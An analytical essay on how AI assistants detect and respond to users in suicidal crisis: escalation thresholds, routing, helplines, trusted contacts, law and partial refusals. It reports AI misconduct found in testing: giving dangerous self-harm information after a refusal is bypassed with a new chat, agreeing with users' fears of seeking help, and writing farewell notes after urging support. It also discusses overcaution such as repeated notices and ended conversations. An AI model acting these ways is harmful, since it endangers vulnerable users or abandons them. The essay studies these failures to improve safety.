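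A response that passes its threshold is better than doing nothing, but another response may be better still. Suppose that asking a direct question has a benefit of 99 in a real crisis and a harm of 1 in a false alarm, while calling the police has a benefit of 120 and a harm of 480. If the assistant is 90% sure of a crisis, the police call is worth 60 on average (0.9 × 120 − 0.1 × 480) and the question is worth 89 (0.9 × 99 − 0.1 × 1). With these numbers, the police call becomes the better choice only above about 96%, because the question provides most of the same benefit with very little harm. A company that compared each response only with doing nothing would escalate too early.

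The threshold applies to each conversation, but 12.5% is an average over all flags. A plain statement of intent may be almost certain to reflect a real crisis, while a dark joke that was also flagged may have a one in 200 chance of doing so. The assistant needs a separate probability for each conversation. The model's stated confidence isn't enough to provide one, since the chatbots in the psychiatric triage test rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of cases. A developer would have to compare the detector's scores with cases that clinicians had labelled, and work out how often a given score was right.

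### Where the calculation can go wrong

A mild response has a low threshold only if it does some good. Suppose an unneeded notice does 1 unit of harm. If a needed notice does 99 units of good, the threshold is a 1% probability of crisis. If it does only 1 unit of good, the threshold rises to 50%, and if it does none, no probability justifies the notice. The study by Ajmani and colleagues gives reason to doubt the benefit, because some of its 53 participants got repeated referrals and none reported using one. One described growing frustrated as the chatbot kept telling her to call a helpline, and she eventually went to sleep. But only four of the 53 had turned to the chatbot with active suicidal thoughts, and zero out of 53 is compatible with around 5% of people using a referral, which would be a substantial benefit from a response that does so little harm.

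B may be negative for some responses. Many of the patients in the Allegheny County study were in serious distress, so the people who referred them had not raised a false alarm in the usual sense. If detention still made matters worse for patients whose cases were borderline, greater certainty about their distress would not have justified it. An assistant has to know both that the user is in crisis and that its response helps people in crisis.

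A false alarm also does more harm to some people than to others. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. The most popular was to acknowledge what the person had said and then show crisis resources. Participants disagreed about connecting the person to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. The researchers also scored how far each participant preferred resources or a handover to continued conversation. This preference was weakest among the people escalation is meant to protect, averaging +0.07 among those with two or more signs of risk and +0.54 among those with suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with +1.30 among those with no such thoughts.

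Their reluctance suggests that a threshold based on healthy users' preferences would be too low for many people at risk. It does not prove that escalation is wrong for them, because a crisis can distort a person's judgement about what would help. If a false alarm harms a particular user five times as much as the table assumes, the threshold rises from 25% to 62.5%. The assistant usually can't tell who these users are, but it can ask what makes contact with another person difficult and offer a choice of whom to contact. A user who dreads a police visit might accept a message to her sister.

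The formula treats each response as a single event, but a user may see the same notice dozens of times. A person in crisis learns from the first notice that a helpline exists, but by the tenth they learn nothing new, and the interruption is just as great and may be more annoying. If the notice's cost is still 1 but its benefit has dropped to 4, the threshold for showing it again is 20%. The novelist is especially likely to see repeated notices, because whatever made the detector flag her first chapter will probably make it flag the next 30. An assistant could show her the notice once and then withhold it until something new in the conversation raised the probability of a crisis. If it permanently ruled out a crisis, though, it would fail to notice if she later began writing about herself instead of her character.

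The company that sets the threshold has more to lose from a missed crisis than from a false alarm. A missed crisis can lead to a lawsuit and headlines, while unneeded notices mildly irritate thousands of people who will never sue. Emanuel and colleagues cite research showing that doctors order more treatment when they fear liability. Regulation may also lead companies to show more unneeded notices. Tang and colleagues point to a California law that requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users with suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and they worry that such rules encourage standard messages that are easy to defend in court but ignore the user's situation. The backlash over GPT-4o shows that users can sometimes push companies the other way, but the loudest of them were defending a favourite model. People who quietly stop confiding in an assistant after a false alarm don't complain,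 so a company has to look for them if it wants to measure what they have lost.

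## When should the assistant hand over to another model or to a person?

An assistant can ask a gentle question on weak evidence because a mistaken one does little harm. Handing over the conversation is a bigger step, and the risk depends on who receives it. Another model in the same app can take over without anyone outside the company learning anything, but if the company contacts the user's sister or the police, they learn something he may have told nobody else. Unlike a model, though, his sister can go and sit with him.

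### Another model

In September 2025, the month after the Raine family sued OpenAI, the company's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a plan to send some conversations to a reasoning model when the system detected "signs of acute distress", whichever model the user had picked. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between a reasoning model and a quicker chat model.

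Once testing began, OpenAI's Nick Turley described the trigger more broadly, as "sensitive and emotional topics". heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be. A painful break-up is emotional without being a crisis, so the broader trigger would apply to many more people.

OpenAI chose reasoning models because it trains them to reason about written safety guidelines before they reply, a method it calls deliberative alignment. In the company's tests, these models followed the guidelines more consistently and were harder to talk into breaking them. This could help in a long conversation, where a model's earlier replies make it more likely to keep agreeing. But following safety guidelines is only part of responding well to someone in distress, and in K-Bench more reasoning did not raise average scores on risky conversations.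 Reasoning also takes time. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), by October 2025 the company was sending distressed users of GPT-5 Auto and its non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant, a fast model, to get them help more quickly.

The second model had access to the conversation so far, so the user did not have to start again, as he would in a separate therapy app. But the system chose a model separately for each message, so the benefit could end when the user changed the subject. If someone writes that he can't go on, and then asks for help finishing a cover letter, the original model may write the second reply. That model would have access to the earlier message, but OpenAI considered it less suitable for the situation.

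ChatGPT named the active model only when asked, and one subscriber complained of "silent overrides", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. Someone who has just disclosed a suicidal thought might take a prominent notice as a sign that ChatGPT was passing them along. A small label showing which model wrote each reply would reduce that risk while still disclosing the switch.

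OpenAI has since removed the router for people on its free and cheapest paid plans, which also ended the routing of distressed users on those plans, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. More expensive plans kept the router. OpenAI said that free users preferred the standard chat. The router had also raised free users' use of costly reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. It is unclear how much of the safety routing remains. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (May 2026) describes safeguards for people in distress, including helplines, model training and reminders to take breaks, but does not mention routing.

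OpenAI does not appear to have measured whether routed users got better replies. The closest figure, from its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), is a 65 to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's standards, but that came from an update to the default model. To measure the effect of routing, OpenAI could have both models answer the same messages and ask clinicians to rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

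The improved default model also weakens the case for routing. If it responds to a crisis as well as the specialised model, switching adds only a chance of error and a change of voice. Routing is more useful when the user has picked an older or weaker model. Fairly weak evidence of a crisis can then justify switching, because a false alarm causes little more than an odd change of tone.

### A helpline on the screen

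A helpline notice is the mildest form of escalation because the user decides whether to contact anyone. When Claude's classifier triggers a banner, Anthropic's partner ThroughLine, which keeps a directory of helplines, chooses services based on the user's location. This avoids the most common mistake among the 29 chatbots tested in Poland, which was giving a number for the wrong country.

Besides crises and fiction about suicide, the classifier flags users who want to help someone else. That is sensible, since a father worried about his daughter can call a helpline for advice. Flagging a novelist's fiction is harder to justify, though some people write fiction about their own despair. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the company would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does, which is reasonable for a notice that users can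 dismiss. Using the resources doesn't affect a user's account, and Anthropic does not send the conversation to the helpline.

After a banner appears, it does not return for about two hours, so the novelist won't see one with every chapter if she asks for several in an evening. But if a user sees the banner while asking about a sad film and writes an hour later that he wants to die, he gets no second banner. Claude can still give him the number in its reply, so each system partly makes up for the other's gaps.

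The banner may also offer a digital safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit that makes free mental health tools. The plan takes about five minutes and includes ways to make the person's surroundings safer. This partly answers the objection that a phone number is not a safety plan. But in the American emergency departments where fewer patients attempted suicide, staff helped patients with the plan and kept phoning them afterwards. Koko's tool is anonymous, so nobody can make those follow-up calls.

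Google's policy, by contrast, is for Gemini to stop the conversation once it has shown crisis resources. Saltz and Leibowicz list two other measures for Gemini, a filter for dangerous content and parental controls for children aged 13 and under. A Claude user who reads the banner and hesitates can ask Claude what happens on a call to a crisis line, while a Gemini user under Google's policy would have to decide whether to call without Gemini's help.

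Clinicians distinguish a referral of this kind from a "warm handoff", in which the first provider personally connects the patient to the next one. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. An assistant can't make an introduction in person, but it could offer to open a text chat with a helpline and, if the user agrees, write a short summary for him to send so that he doesn't have to explain everything twice.

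### Do people use the number?

The best test of a referral message comes from an app that Koko used to run, where people posted about their problems and other users replied. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform for Increasing the Use of Crisis Services*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) used classifiers to find posts that signalled a crisis. Everyone whose post was flagged received crisis resources, and some, chosen at random, also got a short automated exchange about what might stop them from using those resources, with information that addressed their reasons.

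Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the resources. Those who were reluctant most often said that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense. Among those who answered a follow-up several hours later, use of crisis services was 23% higher in the group that had received the extra exchange.

The result is encouraging because the exchange was brief and needed no staff. But only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up, and they reported their own behaviour. If people who had called a helpline were more likely to reply, and the exchange strengthened that tendency, the effect would look larger than it was. Morris also co-founded Koko. The trial did not measure whether the exchange made anyone safer.

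When a user is reluctant to call a helpline, a general assistant could ask why and respond to the answer more naturally than a scripted one. Anthropic's help page already explains that helplines generally don't contact a caller's family unless there is an immediate and serious risk to safety. Users have to open the page to find this, so it would help more if Claude mentioned it when someone said he was afraid to call. However, in Anthropic's own tests, Claude sometimes agreed with users' fears about seeking help.

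We know much less about notices in general assistants. None of the 53 people in the study by Ajmani and colleagues reported contacting a helpline after using a chatbot in a crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their notices in detail but do not report what share of users open one or go on to call. They could easily count clicks. To find out whether people called, they could randomly vary the wording and ask users a day later, as the Koko team did.

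The evidence on helplines is positive but limited. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers at the start and end of their calls. Intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain all fell during the call, and hopelessness and pain kept falling over the following weeks. The study had no comparison group, though, and people often call at their worst moment, so some would have felt better anyway. In a later study, *Follow-up with Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2018), counsellors rang suicidal callers again. About 80% of the 550 people interviewed said the follow-up had helped keep them from killing themselves.

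A trial showing that helplines prevent deaths would be very hard to run, because nobody could ethically refuse to answer half the calls. A call probably helps many people for at least a few hours, which can be long enough for an intense suicidal urge to pass. That justifies the assistant in showing a helpline number, but not in treating the user as safe once he has seen it.

### A contact chosen in advance

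In May 2026, OpenAI added a ChatGPT feature called Trusted Contact. It lets an adult user choose another adult for ChatGPT to notify if the user may be in serious danger from self-harm.

1. The user picks someone in the settings, and that person has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If automated monitoring later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages him to get in touch himself and suggests ways to start the conversation.
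3. Trained reviewers look at the case, and OpenAI aims for them to do so in under an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and suggesting a check-in. It includes no transcript or details of the chat.

The design deals with several problems with false alarms. The user has agreed to it, the warning gives him a chance to speak first, and a person checks the flag before anyone else hears of it. A mistaken message would mean an awkward phone call from a friend, which is far less harmful than a visit from the police. OpenAI can therefore justify sending a message on weaker evidence than it would need for an emergency call.

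The feature protects only those who set it up beforehand. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter found that she, her editor, several other users and a colleague who opened a new account had never been told about it. When she asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, it first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said that the feature was not yet available in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts. It also said that adoption had been good but gave no numbers.

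A suggestion to add a contact during a crisis may come too late, because that person might not accept the invitation until the next day or later. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. OpenAI could do this by asking one optional question when people open an account, as a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact.

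Some of the people most at risk may still decline to name a contact. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Someone who thinks this has little reason to name a friend. Others have nobody to name, or live with a partner who is part of the danger. People who have been through a crisis before may find it easier. Another psychologist, Ursula Whiteside, ran focus groups with people who had lived with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts, and they wanted to be able to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly.

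Human review makes the messages more accurate but is hard to provide quickly at this scale. Suppose 1% of ChatGPT's users had named a contact, including 1% of the roughly 1.35 million people who show suicidal signs each week. Reviewing those 13,500 cases for ten minutes each would take 2,250 hours a week, or 56 full-time reviewers. If only one flag in eight were right, as in the earlier example of a detector with 99% specificity, OpenAI would need about 450. The real number depends on how strict the detector is, and OpenAI says serious cases are rare. But the feature would need more reviewers as more people used it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages they were assigned.

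### Parents

ChatGPT's alerts to parents came first, in the autumn of 2025. A parent and a teenager can link their accounts if the teenager agrees. If the system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm, OpenAI may notify the parent. Parents can't read the conversations by default, and OpenAI says it shares only what they need to keep the teenager safe. In August 2026, the company said it was adding alerts about eating disorders.

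The Youth AI Safety Institute received alerts only on test accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. It concluded that alerts depend on this history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who first mentions suicide on the night he is most in danger may not trigger an alert.

OpenAI disputes the test. It told NPR that a link between two accounts takes several hours to become active and that the researchers had not waited long enough. Tom Siegel, who led the testing, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts (NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026)). OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how often alerts go out and how often reviewers reject a flag. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links the accounts because they are worried tonight needs to know that the alerts won't work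 for several hours.

The institute also found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made to teenagers. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13. Unreliable alerts may be worse than none if parents assume that no alert means their child is safe.

Parental alerts also raise a harder question of consent than Trusted Contact does. A 16-year-old may agree to link accounts because his parents insist, and he can't choose which adult is alerted. For most teenagers a parent is the right person, and a child's greater need for protection justifies overriding some privacy. But school monitoring has already revealed one student's sexuality to their family, and some teenagers are in crisis because of what happens at home. Companies could reduce this risk by letting the teenager name a second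 adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and having reviewers contact that person when the conversation suggests a parent is the danger.

### Reviewers and the police

OpenAI's policy on contacting emergency services depends on who is in danger. In August 2025, OpenAI said it might refer threats against other people to the police but did not refer self-harm cases. Two months later, it wrote that it might share information about a teenager at risk with "parents or emergency responders". The policy therefore gives the most privacy to adults who threaten to harm only themselves.

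OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). OpenAI gave the number in a post about violence and did not break it down, so we can't tell whether any referrals involved self-harm or how many prevented an attack. The company plans to publish its first safety report, with more data, in early 2027.

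If OpenAI extended this policy to suicide and referred just one in 1,000 of the people who show suicidal signs each week, it would make about 17,500 referrals a quarter, nearly 90 times as many as now. Many of these referrals would send officers to people who were never going to act, and such visits can do harm.

Anthropic has separate procedures for when another user or an outside organisation reports that someone may be in danger. It says it assesses how specific and imminent the risk is, but it does not publish what it may do next, so Claude users can't know whether it might call emergency services. Companies should state plainly what they may do in these cases, because people decide what to confide partly based on who might hear it.

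### Consent, and why a company is not a clinician

Trusted Contact and a police referral both pass on something the user said in private, but with Trusted Contact he agreed to this while he was well. He chose the person, knew roughly what they would be told, and could change his mind. This relies on his judgement from when it was most reliable. A referral without consent overrides his judgement on the grounds that the crisis has impaired it, which may be true but is hard for a company to establish from text.

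Supporters of such referrals can point out that therapists sometimes break confidentiality. Saltz and Leibowicz ask whether AI should do the same when a user is in imminent danger. The best-known legal duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. That duty concerns danger to other people, and two years later, in *Bellah v. Greenson*, a California appeals court declined to extend it to warning a suicidal patient's parents. Clinicians must still take reasonable care to prevent a patient's suicide, and confidentiality rules usually let them disclose what is necessary in an emergency, but they have some discretion over how they act.

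Therapists can use that discretion well because they know the patient. A therapist can ask follow-up questions, hear how the patient answers, look at the patient's history and check whether a relative is at home. She usually has the patient's name and address, and sees the patient again afterwards. An AI company may have only an email address and a conversation that could be true, fictional or about someone else. It also has no professional licence to lose if it discloses too much. American health privacy law generally does not cover what people tell a consumer chatbot, so users have little say over how long the company keeps that information or how else it uses it.

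These differences weaken the case for giving companies a clinician's duty to act, but companies still have some responsibility. A company may know things no clinician knows. NPR reported that Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts she kept from her therapist. A company with months of chats, or even with OpenAI's short safety summaries of earlier ones, can have more evidence than an emergency doctor who has just met the patient. It would be strange to let a company use those chats to personalise its answers but require it to ignore them when the user's life is in danger.

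The argument from privacy also concerns other users. Suppose a company called the police for 100 people and saved five of them. If the news led 10,000 others to stop telling the assistant about suicidal thoughts, and even one in 1,000 of them died because they didn't reach help through it, the policy would lead to ten deaths while preventing five. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the company is likely to underestimate the harm, because the rescues would be in the news and it wouldn't see what happened to the people who stopped confiding in the assistant.

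For adults, the most defensible rule seems to be to ask first, then offer a helpline or a contact the user has chosen, and make emergency calls only when the user says he has begun a suicide attempt or is about to. Before any emergency call, a trained person should read the conversation, and the company needs a reliable location for the user. This rule would still fail some people, including those who never named a contact and those who hide how close they are to acting. The company should publish the rule so that users know what could lead to a call before they confide in the assistant.

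### What the law requires

American states have begun to regulate handover decisions, mainly through laws on "companion" chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. The two best-known laws differ on whether they cover a general assistant.

| | California, SB 243 | New York, AI companion law |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| What it covers | Chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations | Systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship |
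| Duty in a crisis | Have a protocol that prevents suicide and self-harm content and refers users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to crisis services | Have a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers users to crisis services |
| What companies report | Protocols and the yearly number of referral notices, from July 2027 | No regular report |
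| Who can enforce it | People harmed by a violation | The state attorney general |

California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of what its maker intended. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. People use ChatGPT and Claude for all of these, but they also confide in them, so the law probably covers both. The law requires companies to use evidence-based methods when they measure suicidal thoughts. Anthropic seems to have prepared for the law, since its published protocol describes its methods as evidence-based and uses the law's phrase "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm".

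New York's law is less likely to apply. To count as a companion, a system must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. The law also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A general assistant with a memory meets part of the definition, and would come closer to meeting the rest if it asked users whether they were suicidal. Because the law is meant to prevent suicide, it would be perverse if a company avoided this good question to stay outside its scope.

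Other states regulate products that offer therapy. In 2025, Utah set rules for mental health chatbots, and Illinois barred companies from providing therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. A general assistant that doesn't present itself as a therapist probably falls largely outside both laws. More states have since passed laws on AI companions, each with its own definitions, so a company that operates nationally has good reason to build one system that meets the strictest requirements.

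Neither the California nor the New York law requires a company to call the police, tell a relative or have a person review the conversation. A helpline notice satisfies the main duty in both. Both laws cover only suicide and self-harm, as do Trusted Contact and Claude's banner. A company can therefore comply fully with the laws and have no plan for a user with mania who is about to spend his savings.

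Companies will have to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year. This count won't show whether anyone called the services they were referred to. Classifier errors would also distort it, since flagging crime fiction would raise the count and missing real crises would lower it. The office would learn more if companies also reported how many flags in a random sample clinicians had confirmed and how many users opened the crisis resources.

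## When should it limit its help, and when should it keep talking?

Handing a user over to another person takes time, and some users won't accept it. Meanwhile, the user is still writing to the assistant and may ask for things that would be dangerous to give him. The assistant can withhold those and keep talking, or it can stop talking to him altogether. People call both refusing, but the evidence is much better for withholding than for ending the conversation.

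### Distance from the means

Means restriction is making the things people use in suicide attempts harder to get. *Suicide prevention strategies revisited* (Zalsman, Hawton and colleagues, 2016) reviewed ten years of research and found that the evidence for it had grown stronger. In Sri Lanka, the best-known case, the suicide rate halved between 1995 and 2005 after the government banned the most dangerous versions of a widely available product (Gunnell, Fernando and colleagues, 2007). This was not a controlled experiment, but trends in unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce and the civil war did not seem to account for the fall.

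Restricting access to the means of suicide probably works because many suicidal urges are short. In *The duration of the suicidal process* (2009), Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 patients soon after a suicide attempt, and nearly half said that ten minutes or less had passed between first thinking of it and acting. Most people who survive self-harm do not later die by suicide. In *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (2002), Owens, Horrocks and House found that between 0.5% and 2% die by suicide within a year, and more than 5% after nine years. So someone who can't act on a brief urge has a good chance of living for many years.

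Information is harder to restrict than a product. If an assistant declines to explain something, the user may still find it with a search engine. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot's refusal prevents suicide attempts. The Sri Lankan evidence therefore supports withholding information only indirectly.

Research on news coverage is a closer comparison. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies of what happened after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. Most readers had presumably already heard of the method, so the danger can't lie only in learning something new. A chatbot's private answer doesn't involve a celebrity, though, and may have a smaller effect.

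An assistant can also compare options, fit its advice to what the user has at home and settle his doubts, which a web page can't do. Withholding this help does other users little harm, provided the assistant withholds only a narrow category of it. A father who wants to make the house safe for his daughter needs to know what to lock away, and the assistant can tell him without explaining how anyone might use it.

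The evidence on means also supports continuing the conversation, because the assistant can't otherwise ask a suicidal user whether the means he would use are nearby and whether a friend could keep them for a while. Clinicians ask these questions as part of safety planning.

An assistant that withholds dangerous information from a user in crisis also has to keep withholding it in later chats. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with accounts posing as users aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic restricts Claude to adults. According to Common Sense Media's *Claude*, testers who had shown signs of suicidal thinking were refused, opened a new chat and received the same dangerous information in detail a few seconds later. OpenAI is trying to close this gap with short notes on earlier conversations. Without something similar, users can easily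 get round even a very good refusal.

### Refusing part of a request

Companies used to train models mainly to decide whether to answer a request or refuse it. OpenAI has moved to what it calls safe completion, in which the model refuses the unsafe part of a request and helps cautiously with the rest. OpenAI made this change in its written rules in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

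Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. One score measures how safe a reply is and another how helpful, and the model's reward is the product of the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a user asks a question that is partly dangerous to answer. With invented scores, a full answer might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A reply that leaves out the dangerous part, says so and helps with the rest might get 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.7. Helpfulness includes supporting the user's wellbeing when the model can't do what they asked, so the method rewards a model for staying useful after it refuses.

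The method of judging the reply works well when the information itself is dangerous. A farewell note contains no dangerous information, but whether it is safe to write one depends on who is asking. OpenAI therefore also trains ChatGPT to consider earlier signs of distress when interpreting a later request.

Partial help can also go wrong when the assistant warns about a danger and then gives instructions that undermine the warning. Common Sense Media found that Claude often did this. When a user asked how to hide scars, Claude explained in detail and only afterwards asked whether they came from self-harm. The question was a good one, but the user already had the instructions and no particular reason to answer it.

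### What the companies' rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) told the model to acknowledge a distressed user's feelings, gently encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources where appropriate. The model was not to diagnose the user, recommend particular treatments or reassure them unrealistically, and it "should never change or quit the conversation". The examples of bad replies to someone who says they might kill themselves include one that just refers them to a therapist and a helpline, and one that changes the subject.

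Adam Raine's parents object to that rule. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that their amended complaint accuses OpenAI of telling its model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed self-harm, as part of a wider charge that the company put engagement ahead of safety. A rule against abandoning a suicidal person can also keep that person talking to a chatbot for hours. But the rule still allows the model to refuse requests during that time, and much of the harm the families allege comes from what the chatbots said and did while they kept talking.

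OpenAI has updated the Spec several times since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. The current version, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five values, and two matter most here. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care means attending to the circumstances of those affected (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the current version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. He quotes a passage on users who may later regret a request. The passage allows the model to raise things they have overlooked and help them reflect, but not to treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made.

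Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on rules, but it sets a minimum for users at risk. Whatever a business instructs, Claude should point people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is in danger, and should tell them what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. Claude can stop suggesting professional help if a user asks, but only if there are no signs of risk. For legal activities that endanger only the user, the constitution tells Claude to weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy and generally to favour autonomy.

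That last principle could do harm if Claude applied it to someone in crisis. A climber who wants advice on a dangerous route has usually thought about it for months and wants to come back, while someone with a suicidal urge may have felt it for ten minutes. The constitution's concern for long-term wellbeing gives Claude a reason to treat the two differently, but Claude still has to judge which kind of user it is talking to.

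### A farewell note

Most farewell notes have nothing to do with suicide. People leave jobs and move abroad, and a woman with terminal cancer may want letters for her children to open when they are older. An assistant should help all of them. If nothing earlier in the conversation suggests danger, it need only ask what any writer would ask, such as who the note is for and why the person is leaving. The answers will usually show whether the note is about suicide.

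The assistant should answer a request for a goodbye letter differently if the user has said he wants to die, now or in an earlier chat it can draw on. Writing the letter can be part of preparing for an attempt, and a well-written one may relieve the guilt about his family that was holding him back. This is plausible but untested, and writing to people he loves might equally remind him why he has stayed alive. The evidence on restricting access to suicide methods gives no reason to refuse, since a letter can't injure anyone.

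The assistant can keep most of that benefit without writing the note. It can say plainly that it won't help with a goodbye, ask what he wants his brother to understand, and offer to help him write a message asking his brother to come over tonight. Transluce found that some newer models urge the user to get support, then write the note anyway.

### A story about suicide

Common Sense Media's testers also asked Claude for a suicide note for a fictional story, and it wrote a realistic one. The reviewers count this as a failure because calling the note fiction doesn't change what it says or how someone could use it. They have a point when the account is a 14-year-old's and full of warning signs, as the test account was. But if an assistant refused every adult for the same reason, novelists couldn't get its help with an ordinary scene.

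A story loses very little by leaving out how a character dies, so the assistant can always withhold that detail, whoever is asking. It has no similar reason to avoid the subject of suicide. *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues, 2010) found that Austrian suicide rates tended to fall after newspapers reported on people who had considered suicide but had not acted on it. The study was observational and covered news rather than fiction, but its findings are consistent with the idea that a story about despair can help a reader.

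When a user asks for help with a story about a suicide, the assistant should be more careful if the character has the user's job, his divorce and his brother's name. It should also be more careful if the story has no plot apart from the death, or if the user asks whether something in it would work in real life, which matters much more for a suicide plan than for a story. An assistant that notices these signs can ask how much of the story is about the user himself. Novelists hear that question all the time, so a user who is only writing fiction is unlikely to mind, and a user in crisis gets an easy way to say so.

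### Putting affairs in order

Requests about wills, passwords, pensions and pets are harder to judge because they are ordinary. Nearly everyone who asks how to write a will is planning sensibly, and an assistant that treated the question as a warning sign would insult many elderly people, new parents and soldiers. Without other evidence of a crisis, it should just help.

The man who wanted to close a savings account, rehome an old dog and write to his brother gave slightly more evidence of a crisis, because he made all three requests in one evening. That is still far too little to justify withholding anything, but the assistant could ask a natural question, such as whether he is moving. If he says he has a job in Lisbon, the assistant can tell him which airlines carry dogs.

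If he says that it won't matter soon, the assistant should stop arranging things and ask directly whether he is thinking of suicide. Clinicians ask suicidal patients about their reasons for living, and for a man who lives alone the dog may be one of them, so finding it a new home could harm him. The assistant could instead offer to find somebody to look after the dog for a week, which deals with tonight's problem and lets him keep it.

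### The tax form

Suppose a user asks for help with a tax return due tomorrow and adds that he doesn't see the point of being alive. Helping with the return isn't dangerous, and he hasn't asked to talk about his despair.

The assistant has good reason to help him finish the tax return. Money trouble and deadlines make some people's despair worse, and the return may be the only problem the assistant can fix that night. If it drops the task as soon as he mentions his feelings, he learns to keep quiet about them next time. Working through the form also keeps him in the conversation, where he may say more.

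The case for pausing is that carrying on straight away treats what he said as a passing remark. Spending 40 minutes on the form also takes up time he could spend talking to someone. And a man who intends to die may want his taxes finished so that his wife won't have to do them, which would make the form part of his preparations for death, like the will and the dog.

Under either argument, the assistant can both help the man with his tax return and respond to his distress. It can first respond to what he said, ask whether he is thinking of killing himself, and tell him it will still help with the return. If he says no, or says that he has such thoughts but no plan and feels safe tonight, they can work on the return and come back to the subject along the way. If the return itself is overwhelming him and he is American, he can get six more months to file by asking before the deadline, although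 any tax he owes is still due by then. If he says he is about to kill himself, the return and any other task can wait.

The order of concern and practical help matters more than how much space each gets. If the assistant leaves its one sentence of concern to the end of a page about deductions, he has no reason to reply by the time he reads it. The question about scars comes too late for the same reason.

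### Does the assistant draw back as the danger grows?

Judd and colleagues tested whether a model keeps talking. They wrote a statement expressing each of seven known risk factors, including hopelessness, a past suicide attempt and earlier suicidal thoughts, and arranged the statements in random order for five fictional clients. In July 2025, 43 American clinicians and trainees put the statements in their own words, sent them one at a time to the open model OLMo-2-32b and rated 829 replies in total.

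Nearly all the replies expressed empathy, but only 41% suggested a specific service and only 14% invited the user to keep talking about the danger. These invitations became rarer as the conversation continued. The estimated chance of one was about 5% when the user disclosed past self-harm in the first message, and 0.8% when the same disclosure came in the seventh. Over the same exchanges the model became more likely to name the risk explicitly, so it seems to have detected more of the danger while inviting less conversation about it.

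Clinical practice, by contrast, favours addressing suicide directly. Judd and colleagues cite reviews in which treatments that did so worked better than those that avoided it.

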